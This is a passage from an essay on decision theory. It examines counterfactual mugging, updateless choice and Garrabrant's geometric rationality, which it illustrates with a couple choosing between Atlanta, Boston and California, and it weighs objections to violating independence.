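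Wei Dai's example also relies on a supposition rule, because the outcome "we both get vaccine A" presupposes that the two women press the same button. One reader replaced the copies with two strangers who don't know their room numbers. Their buttons read "1", "2" and "my room number", and each wins 100 dollars if they end up with different numbers. This is an ordinary coordination problem, in which even a causalist presses "my room number" if she expects the other to.

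In the comments, Nesov extended the point to uncertainty of any kind, arguing that possible worlds can "trade with each other". Suppose a coin toss determines which of two agents will exist. Each could produce either 10 units of what she wants or 15 units of what the other would have wanted. Before the toss, each can expect 5 units if both would work for themselves and 7.5 if each would work for the other. Nesov concluded that an agent should choose a whole strategy and treat her act as one part of it. But the agent who exists receives nothing from the one who doesn't, so she has a reason to make this trade only if she already evaluates her choices from the standpoint before the toss.

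### Garrabrant's two-level rule

Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, a series of posts, rejects independence as a general requirement. He uses the title for a loose family of techniques that tend to maximise a geometric mean, but for this argument he gives a definition. An agent is geometrically rational if we can represent her preferences by a set of utility functions $u_k$, each with a weight $w_k$, as follows. Work out the gamble's expected utility under each function, then take the weighted geometric mean of the results:

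$$G = \prod_k \Bigl(\sum_i p_i\,u_k(o_i)\Bigr)^{w_k}$$

The weights add up to 1, and the utilities lie between 0 and some maximum. With one utility function, this is ordinary expected utility. With several, the rule first averages each function over the possible outcomes, then multiplies across the functions. A small chance of a very bad outcome therefore doesn't bring the score to zero, although it did when we took the geometric mean of a single gamble.

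Garrabrant's agent is a married couple, Alice and Bob, choosing where to live. In the first version of the example, Alice gets 1 unit of utility from Atlanta and none from Boston, Bob gets the reverse, and they have equal weight. Each city scores √(1 × 0) = 0. If they toss a fair coin, each has an expected utility of ½, and the toss scores √(½ × ½) = ½. They therefore strictly prefer tossing the coin to choosing either city outright.

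Under expected utility, a mixture never scores higher than all of its parts, because its score is an average of theirs. As *unpacking geometric rationality* explains, a mixture can score higher than its parts when the two people's averages are multiplied. The rescuer with $r(p) = p^2$ had the opposite attitude to tossing a coin between equally good options.

Garrabrant's example adds a third option. Bob has an 80% chance of being offered a job in California, which he would love and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. We chose the utilities in this table.

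| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 2 | 5 | 10 |

If California were impossible, Alice and Bob would choose Boston, which scores √(2 × 5) ≈ 3.16, over Atlanta, which scores √(4 × 2) ≈ 2.83. But suppose they plan to take the California job if Bob gets it, which has an 80% chance of happening. With Atlanta as the alternative, Alice's expected utility is 2.4 and Bob's is 8.4, for a score of about 4.49. With Boston as the alternative, their expected utilities are 2 and 9, for a score of about 4.24, so they plan on Atlanta. Adding the same 80% chance of California to both options reverses their preference, which violates independence.

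If Bob gets no offer, a trader might expect to profit by charging them a penny to switch to Boston. Garrabrant says they would refuse, because Bob has done well in the possible worlds where he got the job, and they still count those worlds after learning that theirs isn't one of them. Garrabrant thinks this holds even if the job offer was settled before they had compared Atlanta with Boston. In that case they should do what they would have planned, which makes their choice updateless and not merely resolute.

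As far as Garrabrant knows, every argument for expected utility assumes that once an agent observes something, she stops caring about the worlds where the observation came out differently. Hammond's theorem, for example, assumes that each choice depends only on what is still possible. Garrabrant takes counterfactual mugging to show that an agent who is content with her own way of choosing won't stop caring about those worlds. He concludes that a rational agent may have a utility function but doesn't need one.

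Counterfactual mugging supports Garrabrant's view less than he suggests. A person can pay the predictor and still score every policy by its average. She has a reason to care about heads because her winnings there depend on what she would do on tails. By contrast, nothing that happens to Alice and Bob in California depends on where they would go without the job. If updateless choice is rational, one argument for independence fails, but to defend the couple's plan, Garrabrant must also claim that fairness should extend to worlds that never came about.

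Garrabrant acknowledges another weakness in his rule. Adding a constant to one person's utilities makes no difference under expected utility, but it can reverse the ranking under his rule. If we add 5 to each of Bob's utilities, Atlanta beats Boston, √28 to √20. Garrabrant has no settled account of where zero should be. *unpacking geometric rationality* sets zero at what each side would get if they failed to agree. That makes sense for a couple, but less sense for one person with conflicting desires.

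### Utilities that depend on the facts

One reader objected that Alice and Bob could have a single utility function that depends on whether Bob got the offer. For example, California with an offer could be worth 1, Atlanta without one 0.3, and Boston without one 0. Maximising the average then produces their plan, with no need for multiplication, so the plan alone doesn't prove that they violate expected utility.

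But it doesn't cover all their preferences. With the utilities in our table, they plan on Boston if the chance of an offer is below one in eight, and on Atlanta if it is higher. In both cases they are choosing what to do if they get no offer, so a utility function that depends only on the lack of an offer can't give both answers. It would also have to depend on how likely the offer had been.

We could include that chance in the outcome, so that "Atlanta, after an 80% chance of California" differs from "Atlanta, after a 5% chance". Independence then allows the couple's choices, but only because the options in the two cases no longer have the same outcomes. Garrabrant says the couple's preference for fairness concerns what happens in other worlds, so the new outcomes describe the attitude he is defending. His formula still has an advantage, since it uses two fixed utility functions to predict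 the chance at which the couple will switch cities, while the enlarged function needs a separate utility for each chance.

Their wish to toss a coin is easier to redescribe. People do care whether a decision was fair, as Machina's mother did with her treat, so it is natural to want the outcome "Boston, after a fair toss". Another reader asked why Bob doesn't compensate Alice for moving to Boston. Garrabrant answered that he was assuming no adequate compensation was available for so large a decision.

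The same move can make sense of paying the predictor. If being someone who pays is worth more to a person than 100 dollars, she should pay after tails under ordinary expected utility. That may be why some people say they would pay. It doesn't answer Nesov's question for someone who cares only about money.

### Paying when nothing can come of it

The simplest objection to paying is that the coin has already landed, and the person asked for 100 dollars knows she will get nothing for it. In the comments on Wei Dai's post, a critic of Nesov's compared two tasks that each involve writing a program to print 0 or 1. Printing 0 has no effect in either task. Printing 1 loses 100 dollars in the first task, and in the second it wins 10,000 or loses 100 with equal probability. We wouldn't expect the same program to be best for both. Nesov answered that his theory was still a work in progress. Earlier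 in the exchange, he had pointed out that any program the person could write after the toss, she could also have written beforehand as an instruction for tails. This is true, but it doesn't establish which of the two tasks she faces when the predictor asks her to pay.

Those who would pay answer that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays has to pay when asked. Someone who refuses can agree that it would have been good to be that sort of person, just as it would have been good for the coin to land heads. Those who pay also can't appeal to results as easily as people who take one box in Newcomb's problem, because everyone who pays is 100 dollars poorer than if she had refused. People disposed to pay do better on average only if we also count those whose coins landed heads.

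A symmetrical version of the case counts against CDT but does not support updateless choice. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for 100 dollars, then gives her 10,000 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay gain 9,900 dollars for certain, and people who always refuse gain nothing. An evidentialist who has seen the coin would pay too, because her paying is evidence that she would have paid had it landed the other way, and she receives the reward in the world she is in.

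The objection is right that nothing that happens after tails can justify paying. Someone who chooses a policy never claimed otherwise, but she has to accept the same reasoning when the demand is worse than losing money. One commenter had the predictor ask for fifteen murders. Suppose that on heads it would have saved some number of people if it expected her to agree, and that she cares only about the number of lives. If she goes by the average as it stood before the toss, she should commit the murders when that number is above 15. With $r(p) = p^2$, the number would have to be above 45. Another commenter replied that anyone who seemed to face such a demand would more likely have gone mad. That is a good reason to refuse in practice, but it doesn't help a defender of updateless choice who accepts the facts as stated. She must either agree to the murders or explain why her policy should cover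 money but not lives.
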